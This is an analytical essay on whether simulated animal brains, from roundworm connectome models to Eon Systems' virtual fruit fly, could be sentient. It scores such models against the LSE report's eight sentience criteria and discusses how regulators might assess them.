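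Zanichelli and colleagues place models on a scale from pure simulation to full emulation. A model at the emulation end includes a complete and verified connectome, a body as well as a brain, connections that grow and disappear, neurons with several compartments, and systems of neuromodulators that act on one another. When they rated existing models on ten features, none scored highly on all ten, and some features were missing from every model. They consider it an open question which biological details a faithful emulation needs, so a regulator can't yet turn the scale into a test of sentience. The regulator could still use it to ask a laboratory what its mouse model contains.

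### Forty years of the worm's wiring

Biologists published the first connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986. They now have about ten complete ones, covering both sexes and five stages of development, but nobody has yet produced a full emulation.

The main obstacle, which fly modellers also face, is that a connectome doesn't show exactly how strongly each neuron affects the next. Scientists can try to work out these strengths by recording the neurons of a living worm, but they have managed to record only about half of them at once, and different settings of a model can fit the same recordings. To choose between the settings, they need to switch particular neurons on or off and see what changes.

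One of the more complete attempts is *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025), which joins the wiring of the worm's somatic nervous system to a simulated body, senses and surroundings. The researchers sent waves of force along the body, then injected current into neurons that respond to touch. They had fitted the connection strengths to only some of the worm's behaviours and acknowledge that the model may be inaccurate for others.

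Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. A shortage of effort may therefore explain some of the delay in emulating a worm, and the delay doesn't show that the task is hopeless. But the worm is an awkward case for regulating by species. The label "*C. elegans*" fits the Lego robot of 2014, the model of 2025 and a perfect emulation that may arrive one day, so a species tripwire would require the same response to all three. Living worms also differ from one another, but none differs from the rest as much as the Lego robot does.

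### Mice with human brain tissue

A species label can also mislead when scientists have altered a living animal enough. *Transplanted human 'mini brains' mesh with mouse minds* (Cottier) describes mice that a Stanford-led team gave large amounts of human brain tissue. In mouse embryos, the team deleted a gene that controls the formation of the cerebral cortex and the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The mice were born with about half the normal brain volume. The team then placed four human organoids, each with about 100,000 neurons, in the empty space. Within a few months these had grown to around four million neurons and sent fibres as far as the spinal column.

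The human tissue was not an equivalent replacement for the mouse tissue. The Transmitter's *Human brain organoids flourish in emptied mouse cortex* (2026) reports that the mice lacked nearly all of their cerebral cortex. NPR's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026) reports that the team had removed about 14 million mouse neurons. The human cells also did not form the cortex's usual layers.

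Sergiu Pașca, the study's senior author, told NPR that nobody looking at the mice without a cortex could tell that they lacked half their brain. They walked well but did worse at memory tasks, and the human grafts seemed to restore some of what they had lost. Lavazza (2026), in *When sentience becomes a moving target*, adds that ordinary mice, mice without a cortex and mice with human grafts all withdrew from heat and touch in similar ways. But the mice with grafts spent less time in the middle of a darkened chamber than either other group, and stood on their hind legs less often than ordinary mice. Researchers conventionally treat both behaviors as possible signs of anxiety.

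The mice's similar withdrawal responses are evidence of nociception, but they can't show that pain feels the same with a cortex, without one, or with a human graft. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice*, the organoid researcher Simon Schäfer said that the anatomical connections between graft and mouse were well documented but that the study had not shown them working together. Moritz Helmstaedter, who studies connectomes, thought it impossible to tell with current knowledge whether the hybrid tissue reproduces properties of a human brain or only superficially resembles one.

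Lavazza concludes that scientists shouldn't treat sentience in these animals "as a fixed property of the host species". A mouse with a graft might suffer more than an ordinary mouse, suffer as much but lose the usual ways of showing it, or have experiences that nobody knows how to interpret. He wants scientists to reassess the animals' welfare as the graft matures, and oversight committees to have the power to pause or stop the work. The Stanford team had already set a limit based on the state of the tissue rather than the host's species. It ended the experiments when the human cells were about six months old, before they could form a connection that researchers who study human development consider a hallmark of consciousness.

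The label "mouse" was still useful. In Europe, the label alone would bring these animals under the directive, and evaluators could then consider how they differ from other mice. Starting from the species makes sense here because even a heavily altered mouse keeps its brainstem, spinal cord, hormones and body, and evaluators can list the changes. For a simulated mouse, they would have to list what the makers had kept, which might not be much.

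### Two ways to carry the label over

The philosopher Anders Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes one of his examples, in which a person who pinches the simulated tail of an emulated mouse acts on the same cruel impulse as someone who pinches a real mouse's tail. This is a weak argument for protecting the emulated mouse, because it concerns the character of the person pinching and would apply equally well to a convincing toy.

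Sandberg's other argument is better. He expects people to keep disagreeing about whether software can suffer, with no easy way to prove it, so he recommends being "better safe than sorry". He told the news site Gizmodo that it might be best to assume that an emulated system "could have the same mental processes" as the one it is meant to copy.

A regulator could apply this assumption before a simulation is first run, without testing it for sentience, and some of the precautions would interfere little with research. Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. A team studying how a mouse finds its way around a maze might well be able to do without simulated nociceptors.

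But if a team follows that advice and leaves out the pain system, the result is still an emulated mouse, and a regulator who went only by the source animal would still have to assume that it can feel pain. To take the precaution into account, she has to look at what the model contains. She has to do the same to see that the cubic millimetre of visual cortex shouldn't be treated as a mouse. Sandberg could fairly reply that he meant faithful emulations, and that a patch of cortex isn't one, but somebody then has to judge which models are faithful enough, and the species label doesn't help with that. He doesn't worry about every network himself. He told Live Science that he once realised, as he switched off his computer for the evening, that he was deleting a simulated neural network. He decided that it was simpler than the metabolism of the bacteria he was squashing as he walked across the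 floor.

Birch argues in *The Edge of Sentience* that even a complete emulation of an insect, fish or mouse is a sentience candidate only if it reproduces the living animal's relevant behaviour. On this view, the species label still matters because it determines which behaviour investigators should look for, but it doesn't establish that the emulation behaves that way. A mouse emulation would have to do the things that persuade people that mice can suffer, and a bee emulation would have to show different behaviour.

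Birch also asks people to accept less, since a candidate need not be sentient. This makes his claim easier to defend than Sandberg's, but it has the weaknesses of any test of functions. It protects the copy late, and it could miss one that suffers without a body in which to show it, much like Lavazza's mouse that has lost the usual signs. (Whether such behaviour is good evidence in a copy at all is a separate difficulty.)

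For now, Sandberg's assumption would work best while a team is planning a large and detailed emulation, when there is no behaviour to observe and the design is still easy to change, and Birch's condition would work best once a model is finished. Neither proposal gives a regulator a good reason to restrict a crude model because of the animal it came from.

### The objection from physical substrate

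Both proposals leave open the possibility that software can feel, but Seth thinks it probably can't. He points out that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. In his view, simulating something on a computer creates it only if the thing is itself a computation. Even the most detailed emulation of a mouse would therefore be conscious only if the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, an assumption philosophers call computational functionalism.

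Anil Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) defends the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. A Substack review, *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, calls it probably the most developed case for that view. Seth's main reason for doubting that a simulated brain would be conscious is that brains don't divide into hardware and software. An engineer can move a program to another computer and expect it to do the same thing, but what a neuron does is tied to keeping itself alive. Some neurons, for example, seem to fire to clear waste. A program could also pause for a million years between two steps and still perform the same computation, while a living brain has to work continuously to hold off decay.

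*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* draws this distinction more exactly, using a model of a forest fire. Each square on a grid holds a 0 for empty ground, a 1 for a tree or a 2 for a burning tree, and at every step the trees next to a burning one catch fire. The numbers follow the pattern of a real fire, but nothing burns. A duplicate must share the original's relevant physical properties and work by the same causal processes. An artificial heart is a duplicate in this sense, although it isn't a natural heart. A mouse emulation on an ordinary computer seems more like the model of the fire.

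A contributor to *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, responds to the rainstorm example by asking whether a simulated calculator really adds. It does, and Seth can agree, because adding is a computation. The disagreement is about whether pain is more like adding or more like rain, and neither example settles it.

The waste-clearing neurons don't settle the question either. They show that an exact silicon replacement for a neuron would be very hard to build. But their neighbours receive ordinary spikes, which a modeller who knew their timing could add to the simulation. Someone would still need to show that the metabolism behind the spikes contributes to feeling in some other way. Seth offers a theory of how it might, but admits he has no conclusive argument.

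A regulator can act before anyone knows whether software can feel. Seth calls his own position a minority view that might be wrong, and he says nobody should deliberately try to create conscious AI, because doing so would be "an ethical disaster". Someone who found his arguments fairly persuasive might still see a 30 per cent chance that software can feel, and people take precautions against much smaller risks.

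This precautionary reply applies to all software at once, so it doesn't help a regulator decide which programs to worry about. It also gives little reason for precautions to someone who thinks the chance is one in a billion. And precautions can do harm. If rules make mouse emulations slow and expensive, scientists may keep using live mice. Seth also warns that caring for machines that only seem conscious would distort people's moral concern. The reply justifies modest precautions for the most worrying models much better than it justifies a ban on all of them.

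### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers show how the source animal, the substrate and the quality of the copy combine. Let *a* be the chance that the source animal is sentient, and *s* the chance that software can be sentient at all. Let *f* be the chance that this particular copy keeps what matters for sentience, supposing that the animal is sentient and that software can be. Then

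*chance that the copy is sentient* = *a* × *s* × *f*

The multiplication assumes that whether a given animal can feel has no bearing on whether software can. It also assumes that a copy can't be sentient if its source animal isn't. We can now compare a crude copy of a mouse's brain with a faithful copy of a bee's.

| Copy | *a* | *s* | *f* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude mouse copy | 0.98 | 0.3 | 0.05 | about 0.015 |
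| Faithful bee copy | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

On these numbers, a living mouse is more than twice as likely to be sentient as a living bee, but the bee copy is about four times as likely to be sentient as the mouse copy. An inspector who ranked the copies by species would therefore inspect the mouse copy first, although it is less likely to be sentient.

Seth's objection lowers *s*, which lowers both results in the same proportion. If *s* were 0.03 instead of 0.3, the results would fall to about 0.0015 and 0.006, and the bee copy would still come first. The order stays the same as long as *s* is above zero and the same for both copies, but a lower *s* can change how much a regulator should do. If she required a licence for results of 0.05 or more, the bee copy would need one at *s* = 0.3 but not at *s* = 0.2, where its result is 0.04.

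The order depends on both *a* and *f*. Since 0.98 is 2.45 times 0.4, the mouse copy comes first unless the bee copy's *f* is at least 2.45 times the mouse copy's. Species is therefore a reasonable guide when laboratories copy different animals equally well, but a poor one when some copies are much better than others.

Two copies might have different values of *s* if they run on different machines. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* suggests that some analogue chips could physically duplicate simple neural processes. These chips use memristors, components whose conductivity changes with the current that flows through them, somewhat as a synapse changes with use. Seth thinks that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. Someone who accepts his arguments should give a higher *s* to a bee copy on such a chip than to the same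 copy on a laptop, even though the species and the connectome are identical.

The value of *f* is the hardest to guess. Seth argues that if only an extremely detailed model would be enough, this suggests that something other than computation matters. But *f* is calculated on the assumption that software can be sentient. On that assumption, the finest physical details are less likely to matter, so a crude copy has a better chance than it first seems to. If this raised the mouse copy's *f* from 0.05 to 0.25 and left the bee copy's unchanged, the mouse copy's result would be about 0.074 and it would move into first place. Plausible numbers therefore can't settle the order, and a regulator needs evidence about which parts matter and which ones a copy has.

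The formula also leaves out how badly each copy might suffer and how many times its makers will run it. A regulator who thought mice can suffer much more intensely than bees might still look at the mouse copy first.

Because *s* and *f* can't be higher than 1, no copy in this calculation is more likely to be sentient than its source animal. If the chance for *C. elegans* were 0.05, even a perfect copy of the worm would reach only 0.015 at *s* = 0.3, about the same as the crude mouse. A regulator could therefore treat a low value of *a* as a reason to leave a copy alone, but a high value only as a reason to look inside the model. This limit holds only for parts that come from the source animal. If the makers of a worm model add a separately trained controller, or a brain region copied from a mouse, the worm's place in the ranking no longer limits the model's chance of being sentient.

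## Applying the eight criteria to a simulated brain

A regulator inspecting a brain model could start with the eight criteria in the LSE report. They are an obvious list to try because Birch and colleagues hoped their framework would also work for animals other than octopuses and crabs. But they weren't thinking of software, and criteria that can tell a crab from a jellyfish may not be able to distinguish between programs. The simulated fruit fly is a good test case for the criteria because scientists have published its main parts, though its score can't settle whether it feels anything.

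### A brain with one adjustable number

Several of the fly simulations of 2026 start from a model that Shiu, Sterne and colleagues described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). It has 127,400 neurons, all identical apart from their connections. Each rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45. Two equations govern what happens in between:

*dv/dt* = (*g* − (*v* + 52)) / 20

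*dg/dt* = −*g* / 5

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *g* is the input acting on it, and time is in milliseconds. In the first equation, the voltage moves towards its resting value plus *g*, and in the second, *g* fades. When another neuron fires, *g* jumps by the strength of the connection, which is 0.275 millivolts per synapse. Twenty excitatory synapses produce a jump of 5.5 millivolts, but it fades so quickly that the voltage rises by only about 0.87 millivolts. The neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, so nine such spikes would have to arrive together.

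Shiu and colleagues fitted only one number, the figure of 0.275. They chose it so that when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the base of the proboscis, the tube a fly eats with. Everything else in the model came from the connectome, from predictions of which chemical each neuron releases, or from earlier work on flies. No neuron in the model fires until an experimenter makes one fire.

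The team then compared the model with living flies. In one experiment they activated 106 types of neuron in the model, one type at a time, and it predicted that 11 of them would make MN9 fire. When the researchers used light to activate the same types in living flies, 10 of those 11 made the fly extend its proboscis, and so did 4 of the other 95. Across 164 predictions of various kinds, 91 per cent were right. That figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because most of the 106 types do not affect the proboscis and "no effect" is usually a safe guess. Excluding this experiment, 84 per cent of the predictions were right.

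The model also corrected a mistake, which is a better sign of its quality. Biologists had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to food. In the model these neurons inhibited feeding, and experiments on living flies confirmed this. The wiring is clearly responsible for much of this success. With the real connection strengths, sugar made MN9 fire in every run, but when the researchers shuffled the strengths at random, sugar did so in only 1 run out of 100.

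### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, put this brain in a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the announcement, which many people on social media took to mean that somebody had uploaded a fly.

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. Eon's engineers joined three published pieces: the brain model, a model of part of the fly's visual system, and NeuroMechFly, a body with 87 joints. In the company's video the fly follows taste cues towards some food, stops to clean off virtual dust, walks on and eats. Every 15 milliseconds the software turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain, reads a few of its output neurons and moves the body.

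The simulated brain controls the legs indirectly. A living fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from its brain to its body, and Eon Systems uses a handful of them. Some set the direction of walking, one type sets the speed, and another starts grooming. Separate controllers, trained to imitate living flies, then produce the leg movements. Eon compares this to driving a car with a steering wheel and pedals. Its staff chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. They call the fly's vision somewhat "decorative" because it barely influences behaviour, and they acknowledge that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

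Critics thought the public claims went much too far. Srinivas Turaga, a group leader at the Janelia Research Campus, argued in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network attached to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, now head of engineering at Eon, partly agreed, saying the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly". Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* called for careful definitions and agreed measures of success.

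Turaga's objection is convincing about the legs, since the controllers had already learned to walk. It is less convincing about the choice between walking, grooming and eating, because that choice depends on circuits whose behaviour Shiu's team had checked in real flies. But Eon didn't publish a comparison with a brain whose connections had been shuffled, so outsiders can't tell how much of the behaviour in the video depends on the connectome.

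### Receptors, regions and connections

The anatomical criteria ought to be the easiest for software to meet, because a program that copies an animal's wiring copies much of its anatomy. The copy includes brain regions and the connections between them, but not nociceptors.

A living nociceptor's sensitivity to harm depends on molecules in the cell's endings, which a connectome doesn't record, so a copied nociceptor fires under whatever conditions the modeller programs. An inspector could test for this sensitivity by placing the virtual body on a warm surface and then on a scorching one. The model would pass if some receptor responded only to the second. But a modeller can pass this test with one line of code that fires certain neurons above a certain temperature, so the criterion, which was already weak evidence in animals, is close to worthless in software.

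Eon's fly fails this criterion anyway. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (Asis, 2026), which extends the same brain model, states that the model has no sensors for pain or shock. It does have bitter taste neurons, and bitterness can warn of poison, but the definition that Birch and colleagues use refers to bodily senses such as touch and temperature, which don't include taste.

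To check for integrative regions, an inspector could stimulate two senses and look for neurons that respond to both. Shiu and colleagues found 250 neurons that responded to both sugar and water, and the two together activated MN9 more strongly than either alone. Both stimuli are tastes, so this falls short of testing two senses. But the model includes the wiring of larger centres such as the mushroom body, where flies store memories of odours, so it meets the criterion as written.

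That pass could mislead a regulator. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 172,433 neurons built from a different female fly, using the 2024 model's settings. With the wiring exactly as mapped, each of two odours activated 68 per cent of the mushroom body's Kenyon cells, the neurons that encode smells, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a living fly. The most active cells were nearly the same for both odours, and the activity continued after the smell had gone. The region was present and wired as mapped, but it carried very little information about the smell. The team got a realistic response only after reducing one class of synapses to 15 per cent of its mapped strength. A regulator should therefore check whether a copied region can tell its inputs apart, as well as whether it is present.

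The remaining anatomical criterion, a connection from the nociceptors to such a region, is straightforward to test in software. The inspector fires the nociceptors, checks whether activity reaches the region, and repeats the test with shuffled wiring. Minnick and colleagues ran this kind of test on 15 pathways with known functions, such as tasting sugar or escaping from an approaching object. Seven worked as they do in the animal and stopped working when the team shuffled the wiring.

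Some of the failures show how a real connection can appear to be missing. In a living fly, a large escape neuron called the giant fibre passes its signal to a motor neuron partly through an electrical junction. The connectome omits electrical junctions, so the signal stopped there in the model until the researchers added a substitute by hand. A pain pathway that relied on such junctions would also look broken. Eon's fly, however, fails the criterion because it has no nociceptors to connect.

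### Simulated drugs

A scientist can inject a crab with lidocaine to see how its response to harm changes without knowing how the drug works, but a modeller has to decide what a simulated drug does.

This makes it easy for a simulation to pass the drug criterion even when the result means nothing. A local anaesthetic stops nerves from firing, so a modeller could represent it by silencing the neurons that carry the harm signal. That would reduce the response in any model, however crude. Simulated morphine would be more informative, but modellers would need to know which neurons have the right receptors, and connectomes don't list them. A serious test would take the receptor locations and the strength of the drug's effect from living flies, fix both in advance, and then check whether the drug reduced wound-tending without affecting walking or feeding. If it did, critics could not say that the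 modellers had written the result into the program.

The 2024 model can't be used for such a test. Its neurons either excite or inhibit their targets, and the model treats those that release dopamine or serotonin as ordinary excitatory neurons. Living flies need a type of neuron called Usnea to start feeding, but the model predicted that they don't. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, small proteins that carry slower signals. They found that disabling a gene these neurons need to make neuropeptides had the same effect as silencing the neurons. A simulation without neuropeptides would not reproduce this effect or any pain relief that works the same way. Eon's fly therefore doesn't meet the criterion.

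### Trade-offs that a reflex can imitate

At first sight, the simulated fly does rather well on trade-offs between harm and reward. When Shiu and colleagues activated the bitter neurons along with the sugar neurons, MN9 fired less, and strong bitter input stopped it even when the sugar was strong. Strong Ir94e input could not stop MN9 when the sugar was strong. Similarly, activating the Ir94e neurons in living flies made them less likely to respond to weak sugar, but they still fed on strong sugar. The fly seems to tolerate a bad taste when the food is sweet enough.

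Birch and colleagues want evidence of weighing. It isn't enough for one stimulus to block the reflex that another sets off, because that can happen in sea anemones, which have no central nervous system.

It is hard to tell by watching an animal whether it is weighing bitter against sugar or whether bitter is blocking a feeding reflex, but a modeller can inspect the software. In the 2024 model, bitter and sugar activated almost entirely separate sets of neurons, with only two in common, and the bitter signal suppressed feeding just before the motor neurons. That is much closer to blocking a reflex than to weighing, so the criterion is not met. The suppression also depends on the model's assumption that glutamate, a chemical that can either excite or inhibit neurons in flies, is inhibitory. When the researchers made it excitatory, the bitter neurons no longer suppressed feeding.

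A fairer test would resemble the hermit crab experiment. The inspector would put food behind a hot strip, vary the heat and the quality of the food, and see whether the fly crossed a hotter strip for better food. She would then look for neurons whose activity tracked the balance between heat and food quality.

Even this could mislead her if the makers had trained the network by reinforcement learning, which gives a network points for some outcomes and takes points away for others. If the network gained points for food and lost them for heat, the makers would have set how much heat a given meal was worth. The network might then weigh the two very well, but only because its makers had scored it on doing so.

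### Guarding an injury

In Eon's video, the simulated fly stops and brushes its antennae. Virtual dust activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, the signal reaches the neurons that start grooming, and a controller moves the front legs. The LSE report lists grooming as a self-protective behaviour, so a casual viewer might think the fly meets the criterion for such behaviour.

The criterion requires the brain to register where on the body the harm is. The video shows the fly cleaning dust from only one part of its body. Dust isn't an injury, and cleaning one part is no evidence that the fly tells one place from another. To test for this, an inspector would need a way to hurt the virtual body. She might send harm signals from the left middle leg in one run and the right front leg in another. The fly would pass if it tended the correct leg, spared it while walking, and stopped guarding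 it if something more urgent happened. No one can run this test on Eon's fly, because nothing can injure it.

The virtual body can also hide responses that the brain produces. In the 2024 model, neurons that detect an approaching object activate the neurons that trigger escape. Eon Systems hadn't yet built escape into the virtual body, so someone watching it would see no reaction. Similarly, a simulated brain could send commands to favour a damaged leg while the controllers kept producing a normal walk. A regulator should therefore examine the brain's output neurons before concluding that a model doesn't protect itself.

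### Learning from punishment

Eon's fly can't learn that an odour predicts harm, because its synapses never change. In a version of the same brain model, Asis added a rule that changes the synapses through which Kenyon cells pass odour signals to the mushroom body's output neurons. Some of those output neurons make a fly approach a smell. Under the rule, dopamine weakens a synapse onto them in proportion to how strongly its Kenyon cell is firing, as it does in living flies.

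The model had no pain sensors to stimulate, so he punished it by stimulating 12 dopamine neurons directly while he presented an odour. After 30 rounds, the approach neurons' response to that odour had fallen from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes a second. Their response to an unpunished odour hardly changed. This rules out simple sensitisation, which would have affected both responses. When he punished the other odour instead, the results reversed. The model could also learn about a second odour and keep most of what it had learned about the first.

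The model arguably meets the 2021 wording of the learning criterion, but there are several reasons to discount the result.

The software never detects anything harmful. Asis activated dopamine neurons instead, and this shortcut had some precedent because activating these neurons works as punishment in living flies. The odour and the punishment also overlapped completely, and the LSE team's later, stricter wording would exclude such simple associations.

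The more serious reason is that Asis wrote the learning rule himself. He also reversed the effect of 44 neurons that had been merging all odours into one, and multiplied the strength of another class of connections by eight. When he multiplied it by six instead, the simulated fly learned about half as much. Asis lists all these choices and claims only that, given them, the wiring explains why the learning was specific to one odour. That is an interesting result about the connectome, but it is very different from finding that a crab, whose brain nobody designed, has learned to avoid a shock.

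A simulation would pass more persuasively if it showed a harder kind of learning that the modellers hadn't aimed for. Suppose they based its learning rule on measurements of single synapses in living flies, and the simulation then learned to connect an odour with harm that came several seconds later. If living flies could do the same, and the simulation lost the ability when the modellers scrambled its wiring, the result would deserve real weight.

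### Choosing a painkiller

Valuing pain relief is the most convincing of the eight signs in an animal and the hardest to look for in software. A simulated fly would need an injury that keeps producing a signal, something that reduces the signal, and the ability to learn where to find that relief. The inspector could then offer two chambers, one of which reduces the signal. The fly would pass only if it preferred that chamber when injured and an uninjured copy showed no such preference.

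One advantage of a simulation is that researchers can run the same brain twice from the same starting point, changing only the injury. In crab studies, they have to compare injured animals with different, uninjured ones.

A chamber that reduces a simulated brain's damage signal relieves pain only if the signal was painful. A network trained to keep a number called "damage" low would also learn to visit the chamber, much as a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger. A preference for the chamber would be stronger evidence of pain if no one had trained the model to reduce the signal.

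The closest result so far comes from Asis's second learning rule, in which dopamine that arrives before an odour strengthens the synapse instead of weakening it. An odour that follows punishment should then become more attractive, perhaps because it marks the end of something bad. But by itself the change was too small to affect the simulated fly's behaviour. Neither his model nor Eon's includes an injury or a painkiller, so the criterion can't be tested in either.

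### The scores

In the table, "not met" means that the model's design or behaviour shows that it lacks the feature. "Untestable" means that nobody could run the test on the model in its present form.

| Criterion | Eon's fly | Asis's learning model | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | not met | not met | no sensors for harm |
| 2. Integrative regions | met | met | copied with the wiring |
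| 3. Connections between the two | not met | not met | no nociceptors to connect |
| 4. Effects of drugs and natural chemicals | not met | not met | no chemistry that could ease a response to harm |
| 5. Trade-offs | not met | not met | bitter taste only blocks the feeding reflex |
| 6. Flexible self-protection | untestable | untestable | nothing can injure the body |
| 7. Associative learning | not met | met, on the 2021 wording | fixed synapses in Eon's fly, an added rule in Asis's model |
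| 8. Valuing pain relief | untestable | untestable | no injury and no painkiller |

Eon's fly meets one criterion. On the LSE scale, this makes sentience "unknown or unlikely", the same grade as for the nautilus and the king prawn. But the gaps in those animals' scores reflect a lack of research, whereas the simulated fly fails most of the other criteria because the program lacks the relevant parts, as anyone who reads it can see.

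The scores are also easy to raise. Asis's learning rule brings the total to two, which counts as "some" evidence. Suppose another modeller starts from a connectome that includes the nerves of the body, writes a line of code that fires the nociceptors when the floor is hot, and finds that the signal reaches the mushroom body. The model would then meet four criteria, one more than a lobster, which would count as "substantial" evidence. The learning rule and the line of code could take an afternoon to write, and it would be absurd for them to give a program a stronger claim to protection than a lobster has.

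Counting how many criteria an animal meets is informative because evolution produced the animal's features without regard to the list. In a simulated brain, somebody may simply have added the features one by one, so a regulator should ignore the total. She can still use the criteria as questions about the model, provided she also asks how each feature got there.

### Whether an emulation can game the criteria

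In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch calls a similar difficulty the gaming problem. A system games the criteria if it produces the signs of sentience without the capacity behind them. His main concern is language models. They learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their feelings, so a model can write movingly about pain whether or not it has felt any.

He thinks neuron-by-neuron emulations, by contrast, can't game the criteria, so we can take the evidence from them at face value. If an emulation guards a wound, it does so because its makers copied the circuits that make the animal guard a wound, not because they showed it examples of guarding or rewarded it for guarding.

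This argument is persuasive for the 2024 model. Shiu and colleagues fitted a single number to the fly's response to sugar, and one number can't contain instructions for grooming or for rejecting bitter food. Raising or lowering it by 30 per cent only reduced the model's accuracy from 91 per cent to 88 or 85 per cent. The researchers also can't have built in the finding that Ir94e neurons inhibit feeding, because biologists had expected the opposite.

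The network that Minnick and colleagues built further supports Birch. They put it in the NeuroMechFly body and joined the two with fixed rules instead of a trained controller. The simulated fly reached 95 per cent of the odour sources in a set of obstacle courses. When the team rewired the network but kept the number of connections each neuron had, it reached 18 per cent. When they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off, it reached 2 per cent. Nobody had trained the fly to find the sources, and its success depended on the real wiring and on what it sensed as it walked.

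Even so, the rules produced some of the behaviour. They turned any activity in the leg neurons into forward steps, so the fly would have walked forwards even if its brain had signalled backward walking. Stronger activity on one side also turned the simulated fly away from that side, whereas a living fly turns towards it. The simulation therefore found its food partly in a different way from a living fly. A regulator who took its behaviour entirely at face value would have credited the brain with behaviour that came from the rules, even though the untrained network hadn't gamed the criteria.

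#### Parameters fitted to behaviour

Birch's argument weakens when modellers adjust many parameters until the simulation behaves correctly. Shiu and colleagues mention an earlier model with 734 adjustable parameters. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a network with the layout of a fly's connectome and trained it by reinforcement learning to move a virtual fly. Although the layout comes from a fly's brain, the virtual fly moves well because the training rewarded good movement. If the training had rewarded limping after an injury, the network would probably have learned to make the fly limp.

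How much fitting weakens the evidence from a model depends on what the modellers fitted it to. If they adjusted each neuron until its activity matched recordings from a living fly's brain, and the simulation then guarded a damaged leg, the guarding would still be informative. It would be very weak evidence if they had adjusted the neurons until the simulated fly guarded its leg. Likewise, the 2024 model's response to sugar is weak evidence because the researchers fitted their one number to it, but its grooming circuit is good evidence because they didn't fit that number to grooming.

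A modeller can also fit a model to behaviour without a training algorithm, by trying several settings by hand and publishing the one that learns best. Asis reports that he chose his settings before the learning tests and did not change them afterwards. But he saved the rules for two of his three tests together with their results, and he admits that nobody can check the timing from the record. A regulator could avoid this doubt by asking laboratories to register their settings before a test.

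#### Trained controllers

A controller between the brain and the body is a more serious problem, because it may produce the behaviour by itself. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues demonstrated this in *The digital sphinx*, a paper responding to Eon. They connected a model of the roundworm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body and used reinforcement learning to train a network that translated between the two. The fly walked, although the worm's nervous system did not evolve to control legs.

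The reviewers whose comments eLife published with *The digital sphinx* liked the demonstration but found gaps in it. Brunton's team had suggested that a random network would do as well as the worm's but hadn't tried one. Two reviewers pointed out that a worm's neurons produce rhythms when it crawls, which the controller might have used to time the fly's steps. One also asked how the team could have discovered that the model was meaningless if they hadn't deliberately built it that way.

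A regulator would face the same question whenever a laboratory presented a simulated animal that seemed to be in pain. Many of the fly demonstrations of September 2026 would have been poor evidence. One fly played the video game Beat Saber, but Mineault reports that its maker had trained it on a single track and that it made little use of visual input.

Eon's controllers raise a further problem because they learned by imitating living flies, much as language models learn from human writing. If the recordings had included injured flies, a controller might reproduce their limp accurately even though the simulated brain sent only a signal to walk. Birch's reason for trusting emulations doesn't extend to such a system, because the controller can game the criteria even if the copied brain can't.

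The reviewers' request for a random network suggests a test in which the inspector replaces the copied brain with a shuffled one and sees whether the sign of pain disappears. She also has to let the makers retrain the controller for as long as they trained the original. Otherwise the sign might disappear only because a controller tuned to one brain usually fails with any other. If the retrained system still guards its wounds, the guarding isn't evidence about the copied brain. If it can't learn to guard them, the copied wiring is probably contributing something, and Birch's argument becomes somewhat stronger again.

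She would need the training code and data to do any of this, but Eon had released neither a scientific paper nor its code when the reviews of *The digital sphinx* appeared.

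## The order of emulation against the order of protection

Laboratories choose which brain to copy next mainly by its size and how easily they can see into it, while legislators choose which animals to protect mainly by evidence of suffering and kinship with animals already protected. The two orders agree in places, since mice come late in the order of emulation and have long been protected by law. But laboratories started with animals that the law ignores, and most working models are still based on them.

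### How far each emulation has got

The most detailed roundworm model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, BAAIWorm (2024), covers 136 of the worm's 300 or so neurons. It divides each one into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long, includes 14 kinds of ion channel, and connects the neurons to a soft virtual body with 96 muscles. The model's only behaviour is crawling towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag. As of September 2025, no worm model included neuropeptides, although the worm's genome encodes more than 300 of them. An experiment on 23,433 pairs of neurons found that signals in a living worm often travel by routes that the wiring diagram doesn't predict.

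The fruit fly has a far larger nervous system and better working models. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, mapped 166,691 neurons in one male's brain and nerve cord. Seven electron microscopes ran for 13 months, and people then spent about 44 person-years correcting the result. Even so, only about 40 per cent of the connections that the software detected have a checked neuron on both sides. In the rest, the fragment on the receiving side usually doesn't yet belong to any traced cell. Models of the entire fly brain run despite these gaps, as the last section described, but by September 2025 nobody had built one in which all the neurons are active at their normal resting level.

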